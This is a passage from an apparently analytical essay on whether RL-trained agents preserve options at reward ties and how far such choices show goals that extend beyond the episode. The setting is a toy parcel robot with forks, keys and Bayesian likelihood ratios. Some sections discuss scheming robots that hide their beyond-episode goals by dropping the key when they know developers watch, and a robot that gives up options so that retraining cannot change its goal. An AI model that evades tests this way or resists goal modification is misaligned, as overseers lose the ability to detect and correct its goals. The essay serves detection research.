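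*Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) applies the same reasoning to whole classes of equally rewarded outputs. It also considers training in rounds, where the result of one round becomes the reference for the next. An exact tie survives any number of rounds, but in a near-tie the odds of choosing the slightly worse option shrink with every round. With β = 0.1 and a toll of 0.01, the odds of turning right fall to less than 1% of their original value after fifty rounds.

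Developers can also measure the divergence in the other direction, averaging over the reference's outputs instead of the new policy's. The robot still copies the reference at an exact tie, but its behavior at a near-tie can be very different. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves that under this penalty, the combined share of the inferior strategies is at most β/gap times their share under the reference, where the gap is the smallest reward shortfall among them. With an evenly split reference, a toll of 0.01 on right turns and β = 0.001, the bound on right turns is 5%, whereas the usual penalty would leave about 0.005%. The paper's main point is that even under this penalty, one strategy takes over once the gap is large enough relative to β.

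If the reference keeps its options open, the trained model will too wherever the reward is tied. A language model could have learned this habit from human writing, since people often put off decisions they can't undo. The penalty would equally preserve a habit of closing off options.

### Evidence from language models

Training may keep a model close to where it started even without a penalty. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) argues that among the many ways to solve a new task, reinforcement learning finds solutions with a small KL divergence from the original model. The paper's explanation is that the model trains on its own outputs, so it can only reinforce answers it already sometimes produces. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate given answers, can pull it toward answers it would almost never have given.

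Shenfeld and colleagues prove a theorem for rewards of 0 or 1. They show that if we sample outputs from a model and keep only the successes, the resulting distribution is the closest fully successful one to the original. They also show that, under certain conditions, policy-gradient training converges to the closest fully successful policy the model can represent. For example, suppose an untrained robot turns each way half the time, and succeeds on 90% of its right-hand runs and 30% of its left-hand runs. Then 75% of its successful runs go right, and a trained robot that never fails would also turn right 75% of the time. An observer who tested only the trained robot would find the two sides equally good and might wonder why it turns right more often.

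Shenfeld and colleagues trained a language model with 3 billion parameters on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, and a robot-control model with 7 billion parameters on picking up a can. They used GRPO with a success-or-failure reward and no KL penalty. Performance on unrelated tasks hardly changed, but supervised fine-tuning to a similar level on the new task caused much more forgetting. They also compared four training methods on the chemistry questions. The two that learned from the model's own outputs changed the model less than the two that used outside data, whether or not the method penalized wrong answers.

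In one of their tests, a small network is shown a handwritten digit and has to name any even digit if the one shown is even, or any odd digit if it is odd, so five answers tie for every picture. Reinforcement learning again led to less forgetting than imitation of arbitrary correct labels. Shenfeld and colleagues also calculated the fully correct set of labels closest to the original network's answers, and a network trained on those labels forgot even less. This suggests that reinforcement learning ended near the closest solution without quite reaching it.

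Most of this evidence is only indirectly about ties. The experiments measure how far the whole distribution moved and how much the model forgot, but not which of several tied answers it came to favor. Shenfeld and colleagues also say they don't know whether the pattern holds for the largest models, and they did not study reinforcement learning that reuses older data.

Ordinary gradient steps can also exaggerate a starting preference. Suppose a model gives one of three answers with probabilities of 60%, 20% and 20%, and the first two are correct. Discarding the failures would keep the ratio between the correct answers at 3 to 1. But suppose the model has one adjustable score per answer and follows the exact gradient of expected reward. Each correct answer's score then rises at a rate proportional to its own probability, so the ratio grows for as long as the model still makes mistakes. It reaches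 about 10 to 1 by the time the wrong answer's probability falls to 1%, and with unlimited training it grows without bound. A natural policy gradient would raise both scores equally and keep the ratio at 3 to 1.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes this point more broadly. It argues that maximizing expected reward pushes a policy to collapse onto a few outcomes, and that a KL penalty only opposes this pressure and needs careful tuning. The paper proposes dividing the reward for each outcome by the probability that the policy produces it, so that common outcomes count for less. The policy then produces outcomes in proportion to their rewards. If every completed run earns the parcel robot a reward of 1, each final place gets probability 1/4, and the robot turns right 3/4 of the time. This method would therefore favor the side with more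 places, provided that its designers treated each place as a separate outcome.

Experiments with KL penalties give mixed results. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) reports tests on a language model with half a billion parameters. On the PantryPlan task, the model's solution diversity score was 0.91 before training and 0.93 after training with the strongest penalty. On the MathIR task, the diversity score after training with the same penalty was only 0.10, and the model found a correct solution within eight attempts 21% of the time. With another method, which retrained the model on its own earlier successes, that rate was 82%, but diversity was even lower.

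A model may also be unable to represent the policy that the formula gives. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* tests policies that choose each symbol based only on the previous one, starting from eight random base models. When the KL penalty was weak relative to the reward, all eight learned to produce almost only valid outputs, but their entropy fell toward zero. The policy of this type that best covered the reference's valid outputs produced valid outputs only 43% of the time on average, so a policy this simple couldn't both keep the variety and avoid errors.

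Training on random rewards is another case of a tie, because no answer earns more than any other on average. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) reviews reports that such training greatly improved some language models, but not several other model families. One proposed explanation is clipping, a common safeguard that limits how much a single update can change the probability of each token (the unit of text a model produces). If the limit is a 20% increase, a token at 50% can rise to 60%, but a token at 1% can rise only to 1.2%. Likely tokens can therefore gain more probability, whatever the reward. The paper leaves open whether this bias provides a useful learning signal.

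So several kinds of learning algorithm can produce a right turn without any preference about the final places. Rules that spread probability over routes or final places favor more options directly, and an entropy bonus does so when more options also mean more sequences of actions. Choosing uniformly among tied actions is neutral. KL penalties and natural policy gradients mostly preserve the starting policy's preference, though they sometimes lean toward the side where that policy made fewer mistakes. Ordinary policy gradients can exaggerate its preference. Reinforcement learning for language models usually starts from a pretrained model, so if a model keeps its options open, the obvious first check is whether it already did so before reinforcement learning.

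## Which options do goals confined to the episode favor?

A robot can act perfectly on its goal and still show no preference for the side with more places. In the parcel building, each turn leads to a single room after one step, and the two sides differ only after the second step. The extra places on the right can therefore affect the robot's choice only if its goal extends beyond the first step.

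### One step ahead and two

Suppose a goal gives every state a score, and we draw the scores independently from one distribution. At a discount rate of 0, only the next state counts, so the robot compares the corridor with the hall. Turner and colleagues observe that each is equally likely to have the higher score. The robot therefore turns right with probability 1/2, however many places the hall leads to. If the goal instead concerns only where the robot is after two steps, the robot compares L with the best of R1, R2 and R3, and turns right with probability 3/4.

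At a discount rate γ between 0 and 1, both the rooms along the way and the final places count. The robot stays in its final place, so that place counts γ/(1 − γ) times as much as the corridor or the hall. If the scores are uniform between 0 and 1, the probability of turning right is about 53% at a discount rate of 0.1, 68% at 0.5 and just under 75% at 0.9.

The tendency grows this quickly because the robot crosses only a few rooms before it reaches the final places. If it had to cross ten rooms in a row on either side first, a goal about the first ten steps would favor neither side, because both sides would offer ten rooms in those steps.

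Turner and colleagues define the optimal policies at a discount rate of 0 as the limit of the optimal policies at smaller and smaller positive rates, and this affects ties. In the example of the 24 rankings of the final places, with the corridor and the hall both at zero, a robot that gives no weight to anything after the next step is indifferent between the turns. But at a discount rate of one in a million, or any smaller positive rate, the robot still heads for the 4. In the limit, turning right is therefore still optimal under 18 of the rankings and turning left under 6.

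A heavily discounted goal therefore differs from a goal confined to the episode. At a discount rate of 0.5, a reward thirty steps away keeps about a billionth of its value. An agent would almost never give anything up for such a reward, but it is enough to break an exact tie. Only a goal that gives zero weight to everything after the episode leaves the tie in place.

### A key on the last step

Suppose the robot has delivered its parcel, has one move left in the episode and is holding a key. It can keep the key or drop it, and neither choice affects the training reward. After the episode, a robot with the key can enter any one of three locked offices, while a robot without it must go to an open yard.

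If the robot's goal ranks these four places, and every ranking is equally likely, it keeps the key with probability 3/4. (If a robot with the key could also go to the yard, the remaining quarter of the goals would be indifferent instead of favoring dropping it.)

A goal confined to the episode gives no weight to the offices or the yard. Under such a goal, only two end states can differ in value, one where the robot has the key and one where it doesn't. Some of these goals favor having the key and others favor not having it, so if we know nothing more, the probability of keeping the key is 1/2.

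The theorems imply that goals confined to the episode favor neither keeping the key nor dropping it overall. We can model the end of the episode as two states that the robot never leaves, one with the key and one without. Each action then has exactly one option, and swapping the two states turns either option into the other. Proposition 6.9 therefore applies in both directions, so every orbit contains as many reward functions that favor keeping the key as favor dropping it.

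The result is different if we calculate POWER for an environment that continues after the episode. With uniform rewards, POWER is then 3/4 when the agent is outside the offices with the key, and 1/2 when it is outside the yard without the key. By this measure, keeping the key preserves options, but those options have no value to an agent whose goals stop at the end of the episode.

Listing more end states changes the count, as with the painted squares in L. Suppose the robot can drop the key on any of five floor tiles, and a within-episode goal is equally likely to favor each of the six end states. The robot then drops the key with probability 5/6, even though few goals would distinguish between the tiles.

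If the choice comes earlier, the robot still has time to reach an office or the yard before the episode ends. Within-episode goals about those places then favor keeping the key in three quarters of cases, as beyond-episode goals do. The two kinds of goal therefore lead to different predictions only near the end of the episode. If the robot's goals are confined to the episode, its tendency to keep the key should disappear once there is no time left to use it.

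### Goals with no time limit

That prediction is clear only if goals have clear end points, and Carlsmith doubts that they do. One reason he expects beyond-episode goals is that goals have no time limit by default. "Solve the math problem I've been given" is a natural goal for a model to learn, and the model may still have that goal after the episode ends. Developers would have to do extra work to make it indifferent to what happens afterwards, and they may not know how.

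A robot whose only goal is to get its parcel to the right office could keep the key because, if the episode ends while the parcel is still in its gripper, the key would help it finish the delivery. This is a beyond-episode goal, so it fits the prediction, but it is a modest one that involves no plan beyond a single delivery.

Other goals stay within the episode without a time limit. Carlsmith's example is a model that cares about answering a user honestly but not about any consequences of the answer. Similarly, a robot might care only about placing the parcel gently. Nothing that happens later matters to it, even though it never thinks about episodes, so it has no use for the key.

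The incentivized episode is a stretch of calendar time, but a model may learn to measure time in simulated steps, tokens or clicks. Carlsmith imagines an assistant that learns to finish each task within 100 clicks and keystrokes. How long those take outside training depends on how fast the assistant works and how long its users take to reply. He thinks this uncertainty makes beyond-episode goals more likely, because a goal limited in some other unit can easily extend past the end of the episode.

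Carlsmith also gives reasons for optimism. Before a model understands that it is in training, developers can make it choose between reward now and its goal later, and then train against the wrong choice. For example, they could give the parcel robot a reward of 0.1 for dropping the key on the last move. A robot that wanted to use the key later would keep it, and the updates would push against whatever made it do so. Even without such choices, he expects models with these goals to earn somewhat less reward, because they spend effort on consequences that don't affect the updates. Once a model understands its training, however, it might drop the key as part of a strategy, and training on the choice would no longer remove the goal.

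Choosing the key also requires much less foresight than scheming does. Carlsmith doubts that slightly lengthening a model's horizon would turn it into a schemer, particularly if its developers could still modify it throughout the longer period. But if the offices open one minute after the episode ends, the key is useful to a model whose goal extends two minutes past the end.

### When the robot does not know where the episode ends

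A robot with a within-episode goal may also keep the key because the episode might continue. Suppose it cares only about which of the four places it reaches before the episode ends, and it thinks there is a 1% chance that the episode will continue long enough to get there. If the episode ends now, the key makes no difference to its goal, so its choice depends only on the 1% case. It therefore keeps the key for three quarters of the possible rankings of the four places.

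Training can produce the same behavior in a robot that has no beliefs about time. In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2018) argue that when a time limit is part of the task, the agent should receive the remaining time as an input. Without it, two situations can look identical to the agent even though only one leaves time to earn reward. They report that agents performed significantly better when they could observe the time left.

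Suppose the parcel robot has no clock, so when it chooses whether to keep the key, it can't tell if it is early in the episode or on the last move. Each case occurs half the time. Keeping the key leads to a reward of 1 in the early case and no reward on the last move, so it earns 0.5 on average, while dropping the key earns 0. The robot's best policy is therefore to keep the key in both cases.

In other tasks, developers stop each run after a fixed time only to make training easier, and they want a policy that would keep working beyond the limit. Here, *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* recommends "partial-episode bootstrapping", which adds the estimated value of the final state to the reward when the time runs out. If the robot has learned from the early part of other runs that holding a key is worth 0.8, the algorithm adds 0.8 to the reward for keeping the key on the last move. The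 update then favors keeping the key, so the choice is no longer tied, even though the robot never receives any reward from after the cut-off.

An observer therefore needs to know what the robot can observe about time and what the algorithm does when a run is cut off, neither of which is in the reward function.

### A habit of keeping things

A robot with a clock might still keep the key out of habit. If keys often led to reward earlier in training, the robot may have learned from the updates to hold on to keys in general. At the last step the habit doesn't reduce reward, so no update corrects it.

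A simple model shows how far such a habit could spread. Suppose the logarithm of the robot's odds of keeping a key is the sum of two adjustable scores, both starting at zero. The first applies whenever the robot has a key, and the second applies only when there is time left to use it. Runs in which the key leads to reward raise both scores equally. Keeping the key on the last move earns nothing, so choices there change neither score on average. When the odds of keeping the key early in the episode reach 99 to 1, the first score makes up half of their logarithm. Only that score applies on the last move, so the odds there are the square root of 99, or about 10 to 1.

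With completely separate scores for the two situations, the odds on the last move would stay even, and with a single shared score they would be 99 to 1. A real network falls in between, depending on how similarly it represents the two situations.

Carlsmith suggests that a beyond-episode goal could also form when a model reflects on its own desires. Training a model to get gold coins might at first produce only loose heuristics and desires that favor getting coins, which could be enough to perform well for much of training. The model might later reflect on them and decide that it wants as many coins as possible over all time. Carlsmith gives no experimental evidence for this, and he is wary of relying on the comparison with people, since many people never reflect on their goals this way and those who do often still choose short-term goals.

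Before any such reflection, a robot can act from habit as if it has a long-range goal. Changing the locks to take an access card that the robot has never seen used would help distinguish the habit from the goal. A robot that plans to enter an office and knows what the card does will usually keep the card and drop the old key, which no longer opens anything, while a robot that acts from habit is more likely to keep the key.

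### Taking the larger branch and then giving it up

So far the robot has only had to choose the side or the object that leads to more places, and it may not keep those places available for long. For example, a robot whose favorite place is R2 turns right, enters the hall and walks straight to R2, from which it can't reach any other place. Its POWER falls from 3/4 in the hall to 1/2 at R2 one step later, the same as in the corridor it avoided.

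Suppose the robot could wait in the hall. If the reward at R2 is positive and all the rewards are known, waiting only delays that reward, so a robot that maximizes discounted reward leaves immediately. The theorems therefore predict that most reward functions favor going through the hall, but not that the robot will stay there.

Repeated choices make the difference clearer. Suppose the hall has one door to R1 and another to a gallery that leads to R2 and R3, with all four final places still equally far from the fork. The larger branch at the fork is the one on the right, and the larger branch in the hall is the gallery. Of the 24 rankings, 6 put L first and so favor the smaller branch at the fork, while 8 put R1 above R2 and R3 and so favor the smaller branch in the hall. Two rankings do both, so 12 favor a smaller branch at least once, and only the other 12 favor the larger branch both times.

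To find the 12, we needed to know how many rankings fail at both choices, as well as that 6 fail at one and 8 at the other. *From single choice to successive choices*, a post that extends the earlier counting results to several choices in a row, makes the general point that symmetry alone doesn't determine how many reward functions favor every option-preserving choice in a sequence. One also needs to know how the sets of options behind the smaller branches intersect.

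The share of goals that favor the larger branch at every fork can shrink quickly. Suppose ten places are equally likely to be the favorite, and each fork separates one place from all the rest. Nine tenths of the goals favor the larger branch at the first fork, but only half favor it at all of the first five. A favorite place at the end could explain why an agent keeps taking the larger branch, but not why it would stop before reaching any place and keep them all available.

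### Waiting to find out what pays

The most familiar explanation is that the agent doesn't yet know which option will be best. The economists Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, in the same year, studied decisions about land and showed why someone might delay an irreversible project. Rauchs and Willinger (1996), in *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect*, summarize Henry's result that a rational agent will take a less irreversible position today if it expects more information before its later choices. They report that their participants' choices strongly supported this result.

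Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the argument with two periods. A decision-maker can develop a tract of land now or preserve it and decide again later. Development is permanent, and the later benefits of each use are uncertain until the second period begins. Write B_p for the later benefit of preserving the land and B_d for the later benefit of developing it, and let E stand for the average over what might happen. If the decision-maker preserves the land now, the value of being able to learn before deciding is

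option value = E[max(B_p, B_d)] − max(E[B_p], E[B_d])

The first term is the average benefit when the decision-maker learns the benefits and then picks the better use. The second is the benefit of picking whichever use looks better on average, without learning first. The difference can't be negative, because a person who learns first can always ignore the information and make the choice they would have made without it. Fisher stresses that the difference doesn't depend on a dislike of risk.

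The parcel robot's fork has the same structure if its rewards are uncertain. Suppose each final place gives a reward of 1 with probability 1/2 and 0 otherwise, independently of the others, and the robot learns the rewards of the places it can still reach when it gets to the corridor or the hall. On the left it can only go to L, so this information doesn't help, and the expected reward is 0.5. On the right it can choose among three places, so it gets 0 only if all three give 0, which happens with probability 1/8. The expected reward is therefore 0.875.

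Turning right is worth 0.375 more than turning left (before discounting). Each place gives a reward of 0.5 on average, so comparing the places one at a time would wrongly suggest that the two turns are tied. The robot would be right to accept a penalty of up to 0.375 at the fork to turn right. Training alone would teach it to do so, as in the case where the next parcel was quicker to collect from R2.

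Turning right is better only if the robot learns about the rewards before it chooses a place. If it discovers whether a place has a reward only after entering, both turns are worth 0.5. If it finds out about just one of the three places on the right in advance, turning right is worth 0.75, because the robot can go there if the place has a reward and try another if it doesn't. Information about a second place raises this to 0.875. Information about the third adds nothing, since the robot would go there anyway after learning that the other two have no reward. The rewards at R1, R2 and R3 must also be able to differ. If they are always equal, turning right is worth 0.5 however much the robot learns.

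The OECD lists the same three requirements for this kind of value, which economists call quasi-option value. The future has to be uncertain, the decision has to be hard to reverse, and there has to be a chance to learn. Fisher makes a similar point about a firm deciding when to build a factory. The firm gains from waiting only because it learns in the meantime and can still use what it learns to decide.

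A positive option value doesn't always make the flexible choice best. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, distinguishes the value of learning after choosing to preserve from the net value of preserving when one expects to learn. If L paid 0.6 with certainty, learning would still be worth 0.375 to a robot in the hall, but turning right would beat turning left by only 0.275. If L paid 0.9 with certainty, the robot should turn left.

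Economists also disagree about how widely the tendency to delay holds. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher write in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (2002) that the 1974 papers established it for all-or-nothing choices and for benefits proportional to the amount developed. Later authors found conditions under which it seemed to fail for choices about how much to develop, when benefits aren't proportional. Narain and colleagues argue that some of those conditions were sufficient but not necessary, and that the real exceptions are probably unimportant in practice. This dispute doesn't affect the parcel robot's choice, which is all-or-nothing.

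Uncertainty can also explain why a robot would stay in the hall. Suppose the robot can wait for a signal that reveals which places give reward. At a discount rate of 0.99, waiting is better than choosing blindly if the signal arrives within 55 steps. After the signal, the robot has no reason to keep waiting. If its goal is confined to the episode and the signal will come only after the episode ends, it has no reason to wait and should pick a place before the end.

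### Paying for a choice one may not use

In *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, Kreps (1979) studied people who first choose a set of options and later choose one item from it. People with a preference for flexibility consider a set at least as good as any smaller set it contains. Someone with a fixed and known goal can have this preference, because adding items to a set can't make its best item worse.

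A person with a fixed and known goal values a set of options only for its best item, so combining two sets gives a set exactly as good as the better one. Kreps allowed for people who strictly prefer the combined set to either original set. Economists have since interpreted this preference as a sign that people are uncertain about their future tastes.

Suppose the parcel robot can choose between a passage to R1, a passage to R2 and a room with doors to both. If its goal is to reach R2, it has no reason to prefer the room to the passage to R2. But if R1 and R2 each independently give a reward of 1 with probability 1/2, and the robot learns which do before it chooses a door, the room is worth 0.75 and each passage is worth 0.5. The robot would then give up as much as 0.25 in reward to have the second door. A fixed goal can explain why the robot would reject the passage to R1, but not why it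 would give up reward to have both doors.

We can also check the uncertainty explanation against what the robot does next. In later work, Ahn and Sarver study people's choices between sets together with their later choices from those sets, and show when the two are consistent with a person correctly anticipating their later choices. If the robot pays for two doors and goes to R1 on some days and R2 on others, depending on which is rewarded, its behavior fits the uncertainty explanation. If it pays every day and always goes to R2, that explanation looks weaker, and the payment might be a habit or a mistake.

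Agents sometimes prefer fewer options. *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2001) extends Kreps's approach to people who may want to commit themselves, for example because they expect to be tempted later. Its model uses a richer set of choices, so it can also uniquely identify the future preferences a person acts as if they might have, which Kreps's model could not do.

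The robot may have reason to commit itself by dropping the key, because training might change its goal. Suppose its present goal scores the three offices 4, 1 and 1 and the yard 3. If it expects to have the same goal after the episode, it keeps the key so that it can go to the office worth 4. If it expects retraining to make it choose among the offices at random, keeping the key is worth an average of only 2 by its present goal. It should then drop the key to make sure it ends up in the yard, which is worth 3. In this case, the robot gives up options because its goal extends beyond the episode.

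The table compares these agents when no choice affects the training reward, except where uncertainty about what earns reward breaks the tie. It assumes that goals about places are spread evenly across those places, that the agents expect to keep their goals, and that each agent knows when the episode ends unless otherwise noted in its row.

| Kind of agent | Options it can use inside the episode | Options it can use only after the episode | Options it could hold unused |
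|---|---|---|---|
| Goal about the next state only | No general tendency | No general tendency | No reason to hold them |
| Fixed goal about places reached within the episode | Usually takes the branch with more places | No general tendency | Goes straight to its favorite place |
| Within-episode goal, uncertain which places pay | Takes the branch with more places if it will learn in time | No general tendency | Holds them until it learns enough, then uses them before the end |
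| Within-episode goal, unsure when the episode ends | Usually takes the branch with more places | Usually keeps them if it thinks there may be time to use them | Uses them as soon as it can |
| Fixed goal about places reached after the episode | No general tendency, unless the choice affects what it can reach later | Usually keeps them | Keeps them until it can reach its favorite place |
| Beyond-episode goal, uncertain which places will pay | Keeps those that may still be useful later | Keeps them if it will learn in time to use them | Holds them past the end of the episode until it learns enough |
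| Habit of keeping things | Keeps whatever resembles things that paid off in training | Keeps the same things, whether or not they will be useful | May hold them indefinitely |

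## How strong is option preservation at no cost as evidence of a long-horizon goal?

Several of these agents turn right at the fork or keep the key, but only some of them have a goal that extends past the episode. How much such a choice should raise an observer's suspicion depends on how often robots without a beyond-episode goal make the same choice. Bayes' rule puts the comparison into numbers:

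odds after the observation = odds before the observation × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation if the robot has a beyond-episode goal, divided by its probability if the robot has none. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

### What three choices are worth

Suppose the observer starts with a 10% probability that the robot has a beyond-episode goal, which is odds of 1 to 9. This figure and the likelihoods below are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for a real model.

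If beyond-episode goals are spread evenly over the four final places, a robot with such a goal turns right at the fork with probability 0.75. Suppose a robot without one is equally likely to have a short-horizon goal about which place it reaches within the episode, which also gives 0.75, or a tie-breaking rule that treats the two turns alike, which gives 0.5. Its probability of turning right is then 0.625, so the likelihood ratio is 1.2, and a right turn raises the probability of a beyond-episode goal from 10% to about 12%.

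Keeping the key on the last move is slightly better evidence of a long-horizon goal. The offices open only after the episode, so a within-episode goal gives no general reason to keep the key. The probability of keeping it is 0.75 with a long-horizon goal and 0.5 with a within-episode goal, so the likelihood ratio is 1.5 and the 10% prior rises to about 14%.

Now suppose that keeping the key reduces the training reward by 0.05. Some robots with beyond-episode goals will drop it, because they prefer the yard or don't value the offices enough to give up the reward, so let the probability that such a robot keeps the key be 0.6. A robot without such a goal now has a reason to drop the key, and keeps it only by mistake or out of a very strong habit. If that happens 5% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 12, and the probability that a robot that keeps the key has a beyond-episode goal rises to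 about 57%.

| Observation | Probability with a beyond-episode goal | Probability without one | Likelihood ratio | 10% becomes | 10% becomes, if the robot does the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turns right at the fork | 0.75 | 0.625 | 1.2 | 12% | 7% |
| Keeps the key at no cost | 0.75 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 14% | 5% |
| Gives up reward to keep the key | 0.6 | 0.05 | 12 | 57% | 4% |

Whether keeping the key lowers the reward matters mainly because it affects what robots without a beyond-episode goal do. When the reward is the same either way, these robots still have to do something, and half the time they keep the key, as a far-sighted robot would. This limits how much evidence any single tied choice can provide. Even if every robot with a beyond-episode goal kept the key, the likelihood ratio would be only 2, and the probability that a robot that kept the key has such a goal would rise to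 18%.

Habits lower the ratio further. The odds of keeping a key on the last move were about 10 to 1 in the earlier model of a habit learned from useful keys. If half of the short-horizon explanations are habits like this and the rest are neutral, robots without a beyond-episode goal keep the key about 70% of the time, and the ratio falls to 1.06. If more than about three fifths are habits, keeping the key becomes slight evidence against a beyond-episode goal, because the habit produces the behavior more reliably than the goal does.

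### Why training removes the best evidence

A robot that keeps the key when doing so earns 0.05 less reward than dropping it isn't breaking a tie. This choice lies outside the reward slack for any margin below 0.05, and the updates push against whatever makes the robot keep the key. With a KL penalty of β = 0.01, the earlier formula multiplies the odds of keeping it by exp(−5), or about 0.007.

Suppose training makes payment a hundred times rarer in both kinds of robot, with probabilities of 0.006 and 0.0005. A payment would still have a likelihood ratio of 12, but the observer would almost never see one. Nearly every robot would drop the key, so seeing one do so would leave the probability of a beyond-episode goal at almost exactly 10%.

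The observer could instead offer the choice in a situation that training did not include, perhaps with an unfamiliar kind of key. Training won't have removed the payment there, but it also won't have taught robots with short-range goals to avoid paying. If 30% of those robots paid by mistake, the ratio would be 2 instead of 12. So it helps to check that the robot understands the price, for example by seeing whether it refuses to pay the same amount for a useless object.

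### Ten choices by the same robot

Ten keeps of the free key in a row can be no stronger evidence of a beyond-episode goal than one, because the same goal determines all ten choices. A robot whose goal ranks an office first keeps the key every time, and one whose goal ranks the yard first drops it every time, so the probability of ten keeps under a beyond-episode goal is still 0.75. A robot with a within-episode goal that favors ending the episode with the key also keeps it every time. If half of the within-episode goals are like this, the ratio after ten runs is still 1.5. Multiplying ten ratios of 1.5, which gives about 58 and a probability of 86%, wrongly treats the choices as independent.

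Repetition is evidence against a coin toss on each run, which would produce ten keeps in a row about once in a thousand attempts. Suppose half of the short-horizon explanations are coin tosses and the other half are fixed leanings, split equally between keeping and dropping. After ten keeps, the ratio is about 3 and the probability is 25%. Ninety more keeps would hardly change either number, because the first ten have already nearly ruled out coin tosses, leaving only fixed leanings as the alternative.

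Sampling a language model's answer to one prompt a thousand times measures precisely how often the model makes the choice, but doesn't show why. Training ten models from different random seeds helps more, although models that start from the same pretrained network may all inherit the same habit from it.

### When the robot drops the key

In the table, dropping a free key lowers the probability of a beyond-episode goal from 10% to 5%. This assumes that every such goal concerns the offices and the yard. A robot that cares about how many parcels the company delivers next year may have no preference about the key. If half of the beyond-episode goals leave the robot indifferent in this way, and indifferent robots keep the key half the time, dropping it lowers the probability only to about 8%.

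The calculation also assumes that the robot isn't trying to influence the observer. Suppose half of the robots with beyond-episode goals know that developers watch for kept keys, so they always drop the key. Then only 37.5% of the robots with such goals keep the key, compared with 50% of the others. Keeping the key therefore lowers the probability that a robot has a beyond-episode goal to about 8%, and dropping it raises the probability to about 12%. Keeping the key becomes evidence against a beyond-episode goal once more than a third of the robots with such goals hide them this way.

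The test is less attractive than it looked, because a schemer with no reward to chase at a tie may still have a reputation to protect. If the developers retrain every model that keeps the key, the choice affects the updates and is no longer a tie, so a model that understands this has a reason to drop the key. A strategic model might also refuse to give up reward for the key. If half of the far-sighted robots refused, the 0.6 in the table would become 0.3, and seeing a robot give up reward for the key would raise the probability that it is far-sighted to 40% instead of 57%.

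### What behavior leaves undetermined

The likelihoods above came from assumptions about which goals robots have. We might hope to avoid them by watching the robot long enough to work out its goal directly. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to do this by reconstructing a reward function from an agent's behavior.

Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) identifies the main difficulty as "degeneracy", meaning that many reward functions make the same observed policy optimal. As a remedy, it suggests heuristics that pick the reward function under which the observed policy differs most from suboptimal ones. These heuristics can mislead when the training reward leaves choices tied. If the parcel robot always goes to R2, such a heuristic favors a reward function that makes R2 clearly better than L, although the training reward was zero in both. An observer who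 explains the right turn by a strong long-range goal makes a similar mistake.

A horizon is as hard to read off as a goal. Suppose the robot pays 0.05 for a key to an office that it can reach three steps later. Here are three robots that would all pay:

- One has a discount rate of 0.99 and values the office at 0.1, which is worth about 0.097 now.
- One has a discount rate of 0.5 and values the office at 1, which is worth 0.125 now.
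- One has a discount rate of 0 and gets 0.06 on the next step just from holding a key.

The payment shows that the robot values something at more than 0.05, but it doesn't show when the robot expects to get it. We can learn more by changing the building. If the office is thirty steps away, the robot with a discount rate of 0.5 stops paying, while the other two continue. If the key opens nothing, only the robot that likes holding keys still pays.

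Some ambiguity remains even after this kind of experiment. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) examines the case where we don't know how well an agent pursues its goal. It describes an agent by a reward function and a planner, which is a rule that turns a reward function into a policy. Some planner will turn any given reward function into any given policy, since a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce the same policy.

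A greedy planner, which looks only at the immediate reward, can reproduce any policy exactly if the reward is 1 for the action the policy takes in each state and 0 for all others. So even when a robot seems to be preparing for next year, its behavior can also be described as that of a planner that never looks ahead.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest description doesn't help, because degenerate descriptions like the greedy one are among the simplest. This part of their argument is only semi-formal, since simplicity depends on the programming language used to measure it. They conclude that we need assumptions about the reward function or the planner that we can't get from observing behavior.

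Their paper is about inferring human preferences, but developers know more about a model than about a person. They know its training reward, its training history and the network it started from, all of which can support such assumptions. Two descriptions that agree on what the robot does in every possible situation also agree on what it will do after the episode, so an observer worried about its future behavior doesn't need to choose between them. The practical problem is choosing between descriptions that fit everything observed so far but differ on what the robot will do later.

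The discount rate can also become irrelevant when choices are noisy. A common model assumes that an agent takes each action with probability proportional to exp(Q), where Q is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) proves that the logarithm of the observed action probabilities always fits as a reward function. If the robot keeps the key 75% of the time, this function assigns a reward of ln 0.75 to keeping it and ln 0.25 to dropping it, and it assigns rewards the same way everywhere else.

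In this model the value of a state is the logarithm of the sum of exp(Q) over its actions. If all later states have a value of zero, the value of this one is

ln(0.75 + 0.25) = ln 1 = 0

Every state can therefore consistently have a value of zero. The discount rate is then multiplied by zero, so the robot's behavior fits a rate of 0 just as well as a rate of 0.99.

Researchers have ruled out some of these alternatives by adding assumptions or varying the conditions. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) show that for agents with an entropy bonus, behavior under two different discount rates, or in sufficiently different environments, is enough to recover the reward function up to a constant. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of methods from economics and machine learning, notes that researchers often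 assume the discount rate, but cites a result by Abbring and Daljord showing that it can be recovered under certain restrictions on rewards.

More reward functions fit the experts' behavior when the discount rates are unknown. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024) consider several experts who share a reward function but plan over different horizons, such as hospital staff who take patients off ventilators more or less quickly. They show that for one popular class of methods, assuming the wrong discount rates leaves either no reward function that fits or a single one, up to a constant, that may be wrong. With more than two experts, they found in practice that only a small set of discount rates fitted the behavior, so they could often recover both the rates and the reward function.

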